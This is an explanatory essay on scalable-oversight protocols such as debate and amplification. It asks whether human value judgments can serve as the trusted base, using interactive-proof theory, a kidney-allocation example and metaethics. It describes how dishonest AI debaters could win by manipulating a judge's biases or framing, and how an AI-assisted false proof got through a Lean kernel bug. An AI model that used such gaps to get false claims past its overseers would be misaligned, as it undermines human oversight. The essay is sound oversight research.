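# Can Human Value Judgments Be the Trusted Base of a Verification Protocol?

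## What does a verification protocol trust a person to do?

A verification protocol is a procedure that lets a person, or a simple computer program, check a claim made by someone who knows far more and may be lying. Computer scientists have studied such procedures since the 1980s. AI safety researchers began studying them in the 2010s because they expected AI systems to produce work that no person could check directly. They call this problem scalable oversight.

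Most of the proposals split a claim that is too large to judge into smaller sub-claims, and keep splitting until the questions at the bottom, called leaves, are small enough for a person to answer. Everybody accepts the person's answers, and the verdict on the large claim follows from them by rule. This seems safe enough when the question is whether one line of a proof follows from another. But many large claims have leaves about what is fair, or which of two goods is worth more.

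### The trusted base

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines a computer system's trusted computing base as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without doing damage. A component can be trusted in this sense and still be unreliable, because the word means only that nothing else will catch its mistakes. Engineers therefore try to keep the base small enough to examine in full. Likewise, the trusted base of a checking procedure is the part whose output everyone accepts without further check, so an error there passes into the verdict.

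This happened in July 2026 to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its trusted base is a component called the kernel. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule of halving and tripling whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a gap in the kernel's checks, as Lean's creator explained in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A malicious program could have used the gap to get any theorem accepted, according to the release notes in *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), the manual from Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

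A second, independently written checker also accepted the disproof, because the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Lawrence Paulson, who writes about proof assistants, took a bleak view of this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura concluded instead that independent checking still works, since fooling both programs took two distinct bugs. Both can be right, because a second checker helps a great deal against accidents but rather less against an opponent who can search for an input that exploits weaknesses in both.

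Another programmer reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Nobody had to argue about whether the kernel had erred, because a sound kernel would have rejected that proof.

### Provers, verifiers and a pair of balls

The theory behind these protocols begins with the interactive proof, in which a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a stronger prover it has no reason to trust (*Neural Interactive Proofs*, 2025).

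In a simple example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look the same to her, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he answers correctly every time. If they are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be nearly certain that the balls differ in colour, even though she cannot see the difference.

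The example has both of the properties that a protocol needs. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover defends it honestly. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever a dishonest prover does. The example also has a trusted base, which consists of the coin, the hiding place, and the verifier's memory of what she did. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the prover being unable to see her hands. If there were a mirror behind her, he could pass all twenty rounds with two red balls.

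### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a protocol with two competing provers. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same one, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can.

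We can hope that honesty wins because a critic needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge asks her for the count in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and Bob, who knows the true counts, points to it. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob points again. After ten rounds they reach a single number about which Alice's claim is false, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge's only other work is adding the counts. Doubling the range would add one round. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

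A debate follows one path down a tree of arguments that may be far too big to read, and the person sees only the leaf at the end of the path. That leaf has to be something the debaters cannot fake. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a weak image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose pixels but could not lie about them. The method is useless without evidence that the debaters cannot fake, and the paper gives the example of a coin toss that the judge never sees.

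"AI Safety via Debate" centrally claims that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debate assumes this is true in front of the person judging. The paper calls the claim empirical, and lists among the shortcomings of its mathematics that it models judges as "limited but free of error".

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the other protocol, in which the person does more. It begins with a human expert and an AI assistant that at first answers at random. Given a question, the expert thinks of a sub-question that would help and asks the assistant. After several sub-questions, the expert gives a final answer, and the assistant learns from this answer to predict what the expert would conclude with its help.

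At the outset the assistant's replies are noise, and the expert can settle only questions that need no help. The assistant learns to copy those simple answers. With simple answers on tap the expert can manage slightly harder questions, the assistant learns those in turn, and so on up. If all goes well, the assistant ends up approximating the conclusions of an enormous team made up of copies of that one expert. (To save the expert's time, a further model learns to imitate the expert's part.)

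The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the assistant can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since even a 10% gain gives the assistant something to learn from. In tests on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the method did almost as well as training on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the human expert, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the tests did not show whether people can split up real problems.

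The two protocols therefore have different trusted bases. A debate judge decides one narrow point at the end. An amplification expert chooses the sub-questions, answers the simplest ones and combines the answers, and the only standard for a good answer is the way the expert does this. Christiano and colleagues remarked in passing that combining answers "usually involves both facts and value judgments".

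### Three kinds of leaf

Some leaves are formal, such as whether line 14 of a proof follows from line 13. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side alleges that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. The debate narrows to a single inference, and the judge can see whether its conclusion follows from its premises even if the inference uses terms she doesn't know. Computers now do much of this checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), by the mathematician Thomas Hales, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the basic rules of logic, which generally requires a computer because there are so many steps. People keep a smaller task, such as confirming that the formal statement means what its author says it means. This still takes care, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in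 Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends running several tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

Other leaves are empirical questions, such as whether a study has a control group. A judge may misread the study, but a second reader can check it. The early experiments on debate between language models had leaves of roughly this kind. In one from 2024, a team at Anthropic had models argue over comprehension questions about a science fiction story that the judge had not read. The judges, also language models, chose correctly 76% of the time after hearing persuasive debaters and 54% of the time without a debate. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that such tests have clearly right or wrong answers, while many questions do not.

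Her objection points to the value-laden leaf, such as whether a trade-off is fair. Two judges can agree on every fact and still give different answers. There is no study to reread, and nothing corresponds to the proof of "False" that exposed a flaw in Lean's kernel. It is also hard to say what would make an answer correct at all. Irving and colleagues conceded from the start that a reader could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may begin with a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to give it up.

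### A rule for allocating kidneys

In a hypothetical case, a region has 1,000 donor kidneys a year and allocates them by waiting time. An AI system proposes a rule that also weighs age. Under the new rule, 100 kidneys a year would go to younger patients instead of patients over 65, and each would yield five more years of life on average, a gain of 500 life-years. The claim that the region should adopt the rule breaks into three sub-claims: (a) the rule yields more life-years; (b) age may be considered at all; (c) the gain outweighs the loss to older patients.

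A decomposition also needs an aggregator, the rule that computes the answer to the whole claim from the answers to its parts. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) assume that the aggregator is simple and that all parties agree on it beforehand. Here the aggregator is "and", so the region should adopt the rule if (a), (b) and (c) all hold. Only (b) might already be small enough to be a leaf, and splitting the parts further produces leaves of all three kinds.

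| Sub-claim | A leaf beneath it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (a) More life-years | Do 100 kidneys at five extra years each come to 500? | Formal |
| (a) More life-years | Did the survival study compare similar patients? | Empirical |
| (a) More life-years | Does a year on dialysis count for as much as a year with a working kidney? | Value-laden |
| (b) Age as a ground | May a patient rank lower because of age? | Value-laden |
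| (c) Gain outweighs loss | How many patients over 65 would die waiting? | Empirical |
| (c) Gain outweighs loss | Are 500 years of life for younger patients worth 100 transplants lost to older ones? | Value-laden |

Sub-claim (b) is obviously and entirely a question of value. The dialysis question is also one, but it is easier to miss because it sits under a heading that looks like a matter of medical statistics. Christiano and colleagues' worked example, which breaks down a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, also has a value question in an inconspicuous place. Far down the branch for total cost, beneath construction estimates and interest rates, is the instruction to "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", which means judging how much the present should matter compared with the future.

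For (b), it might work to let machines and experts settle the facts and to put a handful of pure value questions to a person or an elected body. This is much harder for (c), because how bad the loss to older patients is depends on how long they would wait, how many would die and what other treatment they could get. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the general point that values are entangled with a large number of facts and cannot be separated from them cleanly.

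The aggregator rejects the proposal if the answer to (b) is "no", however strong the evidence for (a). In a debate, the critic picks the branch. An honest critic who thinks the survival data are poor will choose (a), but one who cares only about winning will choose whichever leaf this judge is most likely to get wrong. Under amplification nobody chooses a branch in this way, but the expert who has read the assistant's estimates must still do the weighing in (c).

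Completeness and soundness guarantee that true claims will very probably win and false ones lose, but only if the person answers the leaves correctly. There are four reasons to suspect that this condition may fail when the leaves are about values. First, people disagree. Two careful judges with the same facts may answer (b) in opposite ways, and Irving and Askell expected some disagreements to survive even unlimited information and time to think. Second, people are inconsistent, and a judge who rejects age as a ground may still put a child ahead of a man of eighty. Third, the same person may judge the same rule differently when it is described as "500 years of life gained" rather than "100 older patients turned away". Fourth, debaters may manipulate the judge. Training them only to win rewards them for finding the wording, order and examples that sway a particular judge, and Irving and Askell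 warned that with a weak enough judge, debate would amplify the judge's biases.

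## Why do the theorems treat human judgment as an oracle?

To prove a theorem about debate, theorists need a mathematical model of the judge. Nobody can describe how a person reaches her answers the way an engineer can describe a calculator's circuit. Theorists therefore model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes in a question and returns an answer, and they assume nothing about what happens in between.

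*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the usual set-up. A machine M represents a set of instructions in ordinary language. At any step, M can send a yes-or-no question to an oracle H and receive an answer. H represents human judgment and any other outside input, such as search results or a camera image. M(H) is M's output when H answers its questions. In the kidney case, M might be "work out the life-years, ask whether age may count, ask whether the gain outweighs the loss, and recommend the rule if every answer is yes". With a different H, the same M may recommend the opposite.

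A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that the verifier has to consult people, who are black boxes, so a theorem that fails when the parties can consult a black box is no use to her. This is a demanding condition, which the most famous theorem about interactive proofs does not meet.

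### Where the polynomials stop working

That theorem is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems for which a verifier, using only a modest amount of her time, can be convinced of the right answer by a single untrusted prover. Here "modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The two classes are the same, so a verifier with little time can check the results of very long computations.

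The proof depends on turning logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula at 0 and 1, but it also has values at other numbers, which the verifier uses to catch lies. She works in a finite field, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with every result reduced to its remainder on division by 101.

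Suppose a prover claims that all four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true, when only three do. The verifier could check four cases herself, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so she needs a method that doesn't check them all. She asks the prover to add up the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1 and send her the resulting formula in x. The correct reply is x + 1, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3. A prover who has claimed 4 must send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values of 1 and 3 add up to 4.

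She now picks a random number for x, say 37. The prover's line gives 75 there and the true line gives 38. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so his line was wrong at almost every x she could have picked. He then has to justify 75, so he sends a line in y, supposedly the original polynomial with x fixed at 37, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75. The true values add up to 38, so this line is false as well. She picks y at random, say 64, computes x + y − xy at (37, 64) herself, and gets 56. The prover's line will almost certainly give a different value. His chance of passing both rounds is at most 2 in 101, and she can make it as small as she likes by using a bigger field.

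With 100 variables, the verifier would need 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ checks. Shamir's proof needs extra steps for formulas that contain "for every" and "there is", but it ends the same way. The University of Washington's *IP, PH, and PSPACE* describes the key idea as extending a function to a polynomial and checking the polynomial at random points.

Now suppose the formula includes a person's judgment. Let x be 1 if an allocation rule weighs age, let y be 1 if it exempts children, and let H(x, y) be the judge's answer when asked whether such a rule is fair. The judge can assess all four possible rules. But the verifier's last step needs a value for H at (37, 64), which doesn't correspond to any rule, so nobody can ask the judge about it. The verifier could extend the four answers to a polynomial and calculate its value at (37, 64), but only after collecting all four. For rules with 100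 yes-or-no features, she would need 2¹⁰⁰ answers, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She can't simply accept a value calculated by the prover, because she doesn't trust him.

In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow traces the failure to this algebraic step. He showed that IP = PSPACE does hold for oracles already extended to polynomials.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that even a cleverer proof could not do without the algebra, at least for oracles in general. If coin tosses fix the oracle's answers in advance, then with probability 1 a single prover can no longer prove everything in PSPACE. The paper's example asks whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the questions of a given length. A computer needs hardly any memory to work this out, since it can go through the questions one by one and keep track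 of "odd" or "even". But suppose there are a trillion questions, the number of yeses is odd, and the prover has convinced the verifier of this. If one answer is then changed, the number becomes even and the prover ought to fail. A verifier who asks a million questions has only about one chance in a million of asking the one that changed, so if the prover repeats his earlier messages, he will almost always convince her again.

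Checking whether the number of yeses is odd is an artificial task, but Chang and colleagues proved the same result for some claims that no counterexample exists in a huge set. "This rule treats nobody unfairly" is a claim of that form. However, people's answers are not random, and their judgments may have some pattern that a single prover could exploit.

### Why a second prover helps

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result usually written DEBATE = PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, it holds for every oracle, and its proof is much shorter.

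Suppose Alice claims that there is a version of the kidney rule such that, for every group of patients, there is a form of compensation that makes the rule acceptable to that group. With 1,000 versions, 1,000 groups and 1,000 forms of compensation, the claim concerns a billion combinations, but Alice and a second debater, Bob, can settle it in three moves. Alice picks a version, Bob picks the group most likely to object, and Alice picks a compensation. The judge then decides whether that one combination is acceptable. If the claim is true, Alice can pick a version for which she has an acceptable compensation for any group Bob picks. If it is false, then whatever version she picks, Bob can find a group that no compensation satisfies. The problems in PSPACE are exactly those that can be written as a chain of "there is" and "for every" phrases with an easily checked statement at the end.

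By the time the debate reaches the judge, every choice has been fixed, so the final statement can include a call to H and still be an ordinary question that she can answer. Fortnow points out, however, that such equalities can fail if a computer with little memory is allowed to send the oracle exponentially long questions. This hardly matters for a human judge, who could not read such a question anyway.

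The theorem's weakness is that Alice, the honest debater, may have to know how the debate would go for all billion combinations to pick the right version of the rule. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the game, and no real AI system could search them all in a long one.

### A million steps, one question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore asked for more. In their *doubly-efficient* debate, the honest debater must be able to win with only a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited. The simplest version assumes that the oracle's answers are fixed, so that the same question always gets the same answer. (They have a separate theorem for oracles whose answers vary at random.)

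The debaters repeatedly halve the run of M, using the same approach as in the debate over prime numbers. Alice claims that M(H) is "yes" and states M's configuration at the midpoint of the run, meaning a complete snapshot of its memory at that moment. Bob names the half in which he thinks she made an error. They repeat this on that half until a single step remains, and the verifier checks that step.

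Suppose M checks 1,000,000 simulated decisions made under the new kidney rule. For each one, it queries H on whether the decision is unfair and adds one to a tally if H answers yes. It recommends the rule if the final tally is at most 10,000. With H's answers the tally would be 10,001, so M(H) is a rejection. Alice claims the tally is 10,000.

Bob has predicted H's answers and run M himself. Asked for the tally after decision 500,000, Alice says 4,870, which is correct. The tally actually rises by 5,131 in the second half, but Alice needs it to rise by 5,130, so Bob disputes that half. For decision 750,000 she says 7,401, when the true tally is 7,402, so Bob disputes the stretch between 500,000 and 750,000. At most 977 decisions remain in dispute after ten rounds, and only one after twenty. Suppose it is decision 612,345, and Alice's tally is 6,008 both before and after it. The judge reads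 only that decision. If she calls it unfair, the tally should have gone up, and Alice loses.

As with the primes, a false total leaves an error in at least one half at every round, while an honest defence of a true total introduces no errors. When the answers are fixed, the honest debater always wins, whereas the prover with the coloured balls still had a one-in-a-million chance of cheating successfully. The verifier reads about twenty snapshots, and the judge answers one question instead of a million.

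In this example a snapshot is only a position and a tally. But if M had to compare each decision with all the earlier ones, a snapshot could contain up to a million entries, and the verifier would have to read twenty such snapshots. For these cases Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *cross-examination*, an idea due to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Alice writes out the whole computation at once, Bob names one line, and the verifier reads only that line and the few on which it depends. Alice might alter the record once she sees which line Bob has named, so the verifier gets the lines from a separate copy of Alice that has not heard Bob's challenge and does not know which line to falsify. This is easy with a language model, since one can put the question to the same model with the earlier messages deleted.

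In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the verifier has to read when the computation uses no oracle. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the verifier reads at most 23 bits. Twenty give the position of the gate that Bob disputes, and three give the gate's output and its two inputs.

Alice and Bob still need answers to all million questions to H, and they get them by predicting what people would say. Only the verifier's question goes to a real person, and only during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that once the system is in use, no human takes part, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

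### Checking M(H) and trusting H

The theorems show that, for fixed answers, if the debater on the correct side plays honestly, the verdict equals M(H), whatever the opponent does. This holds for every H, even one that calls a decision unfair exactly when the patient's file number is even. With that H, the debate would still work, and it would reliably establish whether more than 10,000 of the files have even numbers.

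The proof works for every oracle, so it cannot depend on H being wise, or even sane. The mathematics deals only with checking that the verdict equals M(H), not with deciding whether to trust H.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly close this gap by definition. Their motivating example is a long legal contract drafted by an AI system, and they count each passage as correct if a human judges it correct. This is reasonable for a contract, because a court may have to settle what it means. It is much less reasonable for fairness, unless one thinks that a rule is fair simply because the judge calls it fair. They concede that human judgment is "fallible in many ways", and they leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness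 of debate outputs.

The argument from the protocol to a trustworthy verdict therefore needs more than the theorem. Laid out in full, it has seven premises.

1. There is a procedure M, which everybody accepts in advance, that settles the claim by putting short questions to a judge.
2. The judge behaves like an oracle H. Each question has one answer, and it does not depend on who asks, when they ask, or what she has just heard.
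3. Both debaters know H's answers or can predict them.
4. The debater on the correct side plays honestly and has enough computing power to run M.
5. If premises 1 to 4 hold, the verdict equals M(H).
6. H's answers to the questions that M asks are correct.
7. If H's answers are correct, then M(H) is the correct answer to the original claim.

It follows that the verdict is correct. Only premise 5 is a theorem, and the rest are claims about people, AI systems and the subject in dispute.

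Premise 1 is easy to overlook. In the current theorems, the verifier has a description of M but lacks the time to run it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which she has no description of the computation because nobody knows how to do the task. "This is the fairest way to allocate kidneys" may be such a case. Everyone can agree on a tally with a threshold of 10,000 once it is written down, but premise 7 requires them to agree that it measures fairness, and they may not.

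Premise 2 can be defended at the expense of premise 6. A judge who approves "500 years of life gained" and rejects "100 older patients turned away" seems to violate premise 2, since she has given two answers about one rule. But an oracle takes strings of text as input, and these are two different strings, so H may answer them differently under the model. This reading preserves premise 2 but violates premise 6, because the two answers cannot both be correct. A judge whom a debater can sway raises the same choice. If the debater's speech is part of the question, H remains a fixed function, but its answers depend on who spoke well.

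Premise 3 also matters for values, because if Alice and Bob predict a judge's moral views badly, an honest Bob may point to a step on which the judge then sides with Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether their results would still hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct copy of the oracle.

### Can a single prover manage after all?

The second AI system is included because of premise 4, but some researchers would rather do without it. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able systems that are properly motivated to oppose each other, one of them truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. A protocol with a single prover would not need these assumptions.

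*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover protocol can handle all t-step computations that consult a random oracle if the number of questions the verifier puts to the oracle grows more slowly than t. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".) This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power, an assumption cryptographers usually use to get around such impossibility results.

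The proof is a more delicate version of the argument about odd and even. In the kidney tally, a dishonest prover could pretend that H called one decision fair when H calls it unfair, and otherwise follow the honest protocol. His messages would be exactly those of an honest prover in a world where the tally is 10,000. A verifier who checks 1,000 of the million answers at random has a one in a thousand chance of noticing the lie. In a debate she doesn't have to search, because Bob tells her to check decision 612,345.

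*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes two ways around the limit and adds a third. The first relies on an honest opponent, as in debate, and the second on a computation whose result holds even if a few answers are wrong. In the third, the oracle digitally signs every answer, so a prover cannot invent any. The oracle may be a person, such as a physician who signs her medical judgments, but a signature only proves that an answer is hers. She also has to give each answer before she can sign it, so in the kidney example she would still have to judge all million decisions, although the verifier would save time.

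Chen and colleagues found another way around this, again using polynomials. Their protocol requires the oracle itself to be a *low-degree* polynomial over a finite field, meaning that its highest power is small compared with the size of the field. The prover runs M and records every question to the oracle and every answer. He encodes the questions as one polynomial, G, and the answers as another, F, and commits to both with a cryptographic scheme that prevents him from changing them later. He then proves that M accepts given these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle one question, G(u). The oracle's reply must equal F(u).

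One question is enough because if the prover has falsified even one answer in a million, F is a different polynomial from the true one, and two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 10 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, he would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing, unless he could break the cryptography. The drawback is that the oracle must answer at every point of the field, including points like (37, 64) that correspond to no real question.

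### Could value judgments be polynomials?

A judge who answers yes or no cannot meet the formal definition of a low-degree oracle unless she gives the same answer to every question. Chen and colleagues define such an oracle by a polynomial in one variable, where each possible question is a point in the field. A nonconstant polynomial takes any one value at most as many times as its degree, so if it takes only the values 0 and 1 on all the questions, its degree must be at least half the number of questions. For 40-bit questions, that is more than 500 billion.

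One suggested route for databases is to extend the stored entries to a polynomial in many variables. Any table of yes-or-no answers has such an extension, and a computer that holds the whole table can calculate the polynomial's value at any point. To do the same with human judgment, a person would have to answer every question in advance.

A judge who gave scores would have a better chance. If she rated each allocation by adding two points for every year of life gained and one for every year the patient has waited, her ratings would be a polynomial of degree 1. A more elaborate rule, with 20 features and every interaction between pairs of them, would depend on 211 numbers. But 211 well-chosen questions would reveal all of these numbers, and anyone could then work out the rest of her ratings without her. The scoring rule could become part of M, and the oracle would no longer be needed.

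Real judges can also make exceptions. Somebody who rates a thousand patients by the formula may decide that one of them, who lost an earlier transplant through a surgeon's mistake, deserves to go first, without changing her mind about the other 999. A low-degree polynomial cannot do this, because changing it at one point means changing it nearly everywhere. Barbara and colleagues note that their proof, which depends on pairs of oracles that differ in only a few answers, does not seem to carry over to low-degree oracles, because any two of these differ in most of their answers. But two human judges can agree on almost everything and disagree about a single case.

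Human judgments have a loose structure, since similar cases tend to get similar answers, and Chen and colleagues present their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If a model could learn a judge's views well enough to stand in for her, the theorems would no longer need to treat her judgment as an oracle, because a neural network with known weights is an ordinary computation. Chiesa and colleagues note that cryptographers can already prove that a given network, even a large language model, produced a given output. A single prover could then show that M had consulted the model correctly. But the model would replace the judge in the trusted base, and someone would still have to find out whether it answers as she would, including when she would make an exception.

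## What would make a value judgment correct?

We can check whether a model answers as a judge would by asking the judge, but to check whether the judge's answer is correct, we need to know what to compare it with. Soundness means that false claims lose, so it has no definite meaning for a value-laden claim until somebody explains what would make the claim false.

Sub-claim (b) of the kidney case, whether a patient may rank lower because of age, is a good test question. Philosophers disagree about what would make an answer to such a question correct, and one of the oldest forms of this disagreement is in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love pious acts and no others. But Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks an act is pious because the gods love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*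 explains that the philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a dispute over the "order of determination".

The same question arises if a judge takes the place of the gods. If she says, correctly, that age may count, either she says so because it is true, or it is true because she says so. A transcript of the debate would look the same in both cases. The difference matters when she is tired, prejudiced or swayed by a clever debater, because in the first case her answers can then be wrong, while in the second the truth changes with them.

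Detection, the first account in the table, sides with Socrates. The other three side with Euthyphro but disagree about whose response counts.

| Account | "Age may count" is true if… | A judge who says "no" is then wrong because… |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | age is a permissible ground, whatever anyone thinks | she has missed a moral fact |
| Constitution | the judge says so | (this cannot happen) |
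| Idealisation | she would say so if informed and impartial | ignorance or partiality has swayed her |
| Authority | the body entitled to decide has said so | she has no power to overrule that body |

### The judge as an instrument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes realism about something, in the traditional sense, as the view that it exists independently of minds. If moral facts exist in this way, the judge's role is to detect them, and she can be wrong in the ordinary sense, so soundness has its full meaning. If age is in fact an impermissible ground, a hundred judges who approve of it are all mistaken, and even a flawless debate will carry their mistake into the verdict.

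This fits the way people talk about moral change. The philosopher Simon Blackburn imagines everyone coming to think that maltreating animals is permissible. In his view this would do nothing to make it permissible, and would only mean that "everybody has deteriorated".

Nobody knows how to check whether a value judgment is correct. Wright's work on shape and colour shows what is missing. People judge by eye whether a tabletop is square, but they can also measure its sides and angles, and they trust the measurements when the two disagree. Leaf (b) has no such measurement. Someone who thinks the judge is wrong about age can offer her only another moral judgment, perhaps his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists how we could learn about moral facts, "if there are any", among the central questions of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Moral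 facts that nobody could learn would not help a protocol, because nobody could ever tell whether it was sound.

A realist can reply that some errors can be detected without a way to measure correctness directly. The proof of "False" exposed the bug in Lean's kernel without anyone having to settle the Collatz conjecture. Similarly, a judge who approves a policy described as "500 years of life gained" and rejects the same policy described as "100 older patients turned away" has made at least one mistake, whatever the moral facts are. Realists also point out that few people consider arithmetic a matter of opinion, even though mathematicians have no instrument for inspecting numbers.

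These replies cover only part of the problem. Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, but there is no comparable agreement about what settles a moral question. Checking for contradictions catches a careless judge, but not one who is consistently prejudiced against old people, or a whole society that shares the prejudice. Careful reflection might expose a shared prejudice, but the realist would still have to explain why reflection leads towards the moral facts.

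### A judge who cannot be wrong

If the judge's answers constitute correctness, the difficulty disappears. In the simplest version of this view, age may count if the judge says it may. Premise 6, that H's answers are correct, is then automatically true, and soundness amounts to the theorem already proved, that the verdict equals M(H).

But the guarantee becomes almost useless. Suppose a debater flatters the judge until she agrees that age may count. On this account he has made (b) true, so he hasn't misled her about it. No debater can win with a false answer to a value-laden leaf, because any answer he gets from the judge is true once she gives it. If she later changes her mind, the truth changes too. And if she approves the rule under one description and rejects it under another, the same rule is both fair and unfair, unless fairness is a property of descriptions rather than rules.

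The idea that judges are infallible is also implausible for more ordinary reasons. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that if holding a moral attitude makes it right for you, moral progress is impossible and reflection is pointless, since you are already as discerning as you could be. Gert's *Response-Dependent Theories* (2013) observes that we can think someone's moral view is mistaken without doubting that she is sincere or understands the words. People who change their minds about age usually say they used to be wrong.

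Defenders reply that truth can depend on responses without depending on every response, and they use colour as their model. On Wright's account, a thing is red if suitable observers, such as attentive people with normal eyesight, would judge it red in suitable conditions, such as outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. A colour-blind person at dusk can therefore be wrong about a tomato's colour, even though only human responses make it red.

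For this to work, the list of conditions has to meet two requirements. First, it can't just be "whatever it takes to get the answer right". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* points out that even roundness would then count as response-dependent, since a perfect detector of roundness in perfect conditions is never wrong about what is round. Second, the list can't assume the kind of facts that the judgments are supposed to settle. The conditions for colour meet both requirements, because we can tell whether the light is good without knowing what colour the tomato is.

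Wright tried the same approach on a moral example, whether a remark by a man called Jones was culpably insensitive. The judge must attend closely, know Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, and make no mistake of fact or logic. She must also be morally suitable to judge. This last condition makes the case unlike colour, because whether someone is morally suitable is itself a moral question.

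The same thing happens with kidneys. We would want a judge of (b) who has no prejudice against older people. But whether a judge who counts age is prejudiced depends on whether age is a fair ground, so whoever screens the judges for prejudice has to answer (b) first. Choosing the judge is therefore a value-laden decision made before any debate begins.

Another repair defines moral truth by people's present responses. If everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, grass would still be green, because the judgments that count are those of people with our present eyesight. Moral truth would likewise stay the same if everyone's moral judgment got worse. But our present mistakes would also still count as correct, even if people later came to judge better.

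### What the judge would have said

On idealised accounts, moral truth still depends on judges, but on what they would say in better conditions. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952, proposing that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and perceives everything, and Firth accepted that any plausible account of it would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such an observer is too unlike human beings. It is unclear how we could find out how it would react, or why its reactions should bind us.

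David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines a value as something we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis listed several questions this raises, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The second question is awkward for a protocol, because two informed and impartial judges might still disagree about age. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) treats this failure to converge as a recurring problem for such theories.

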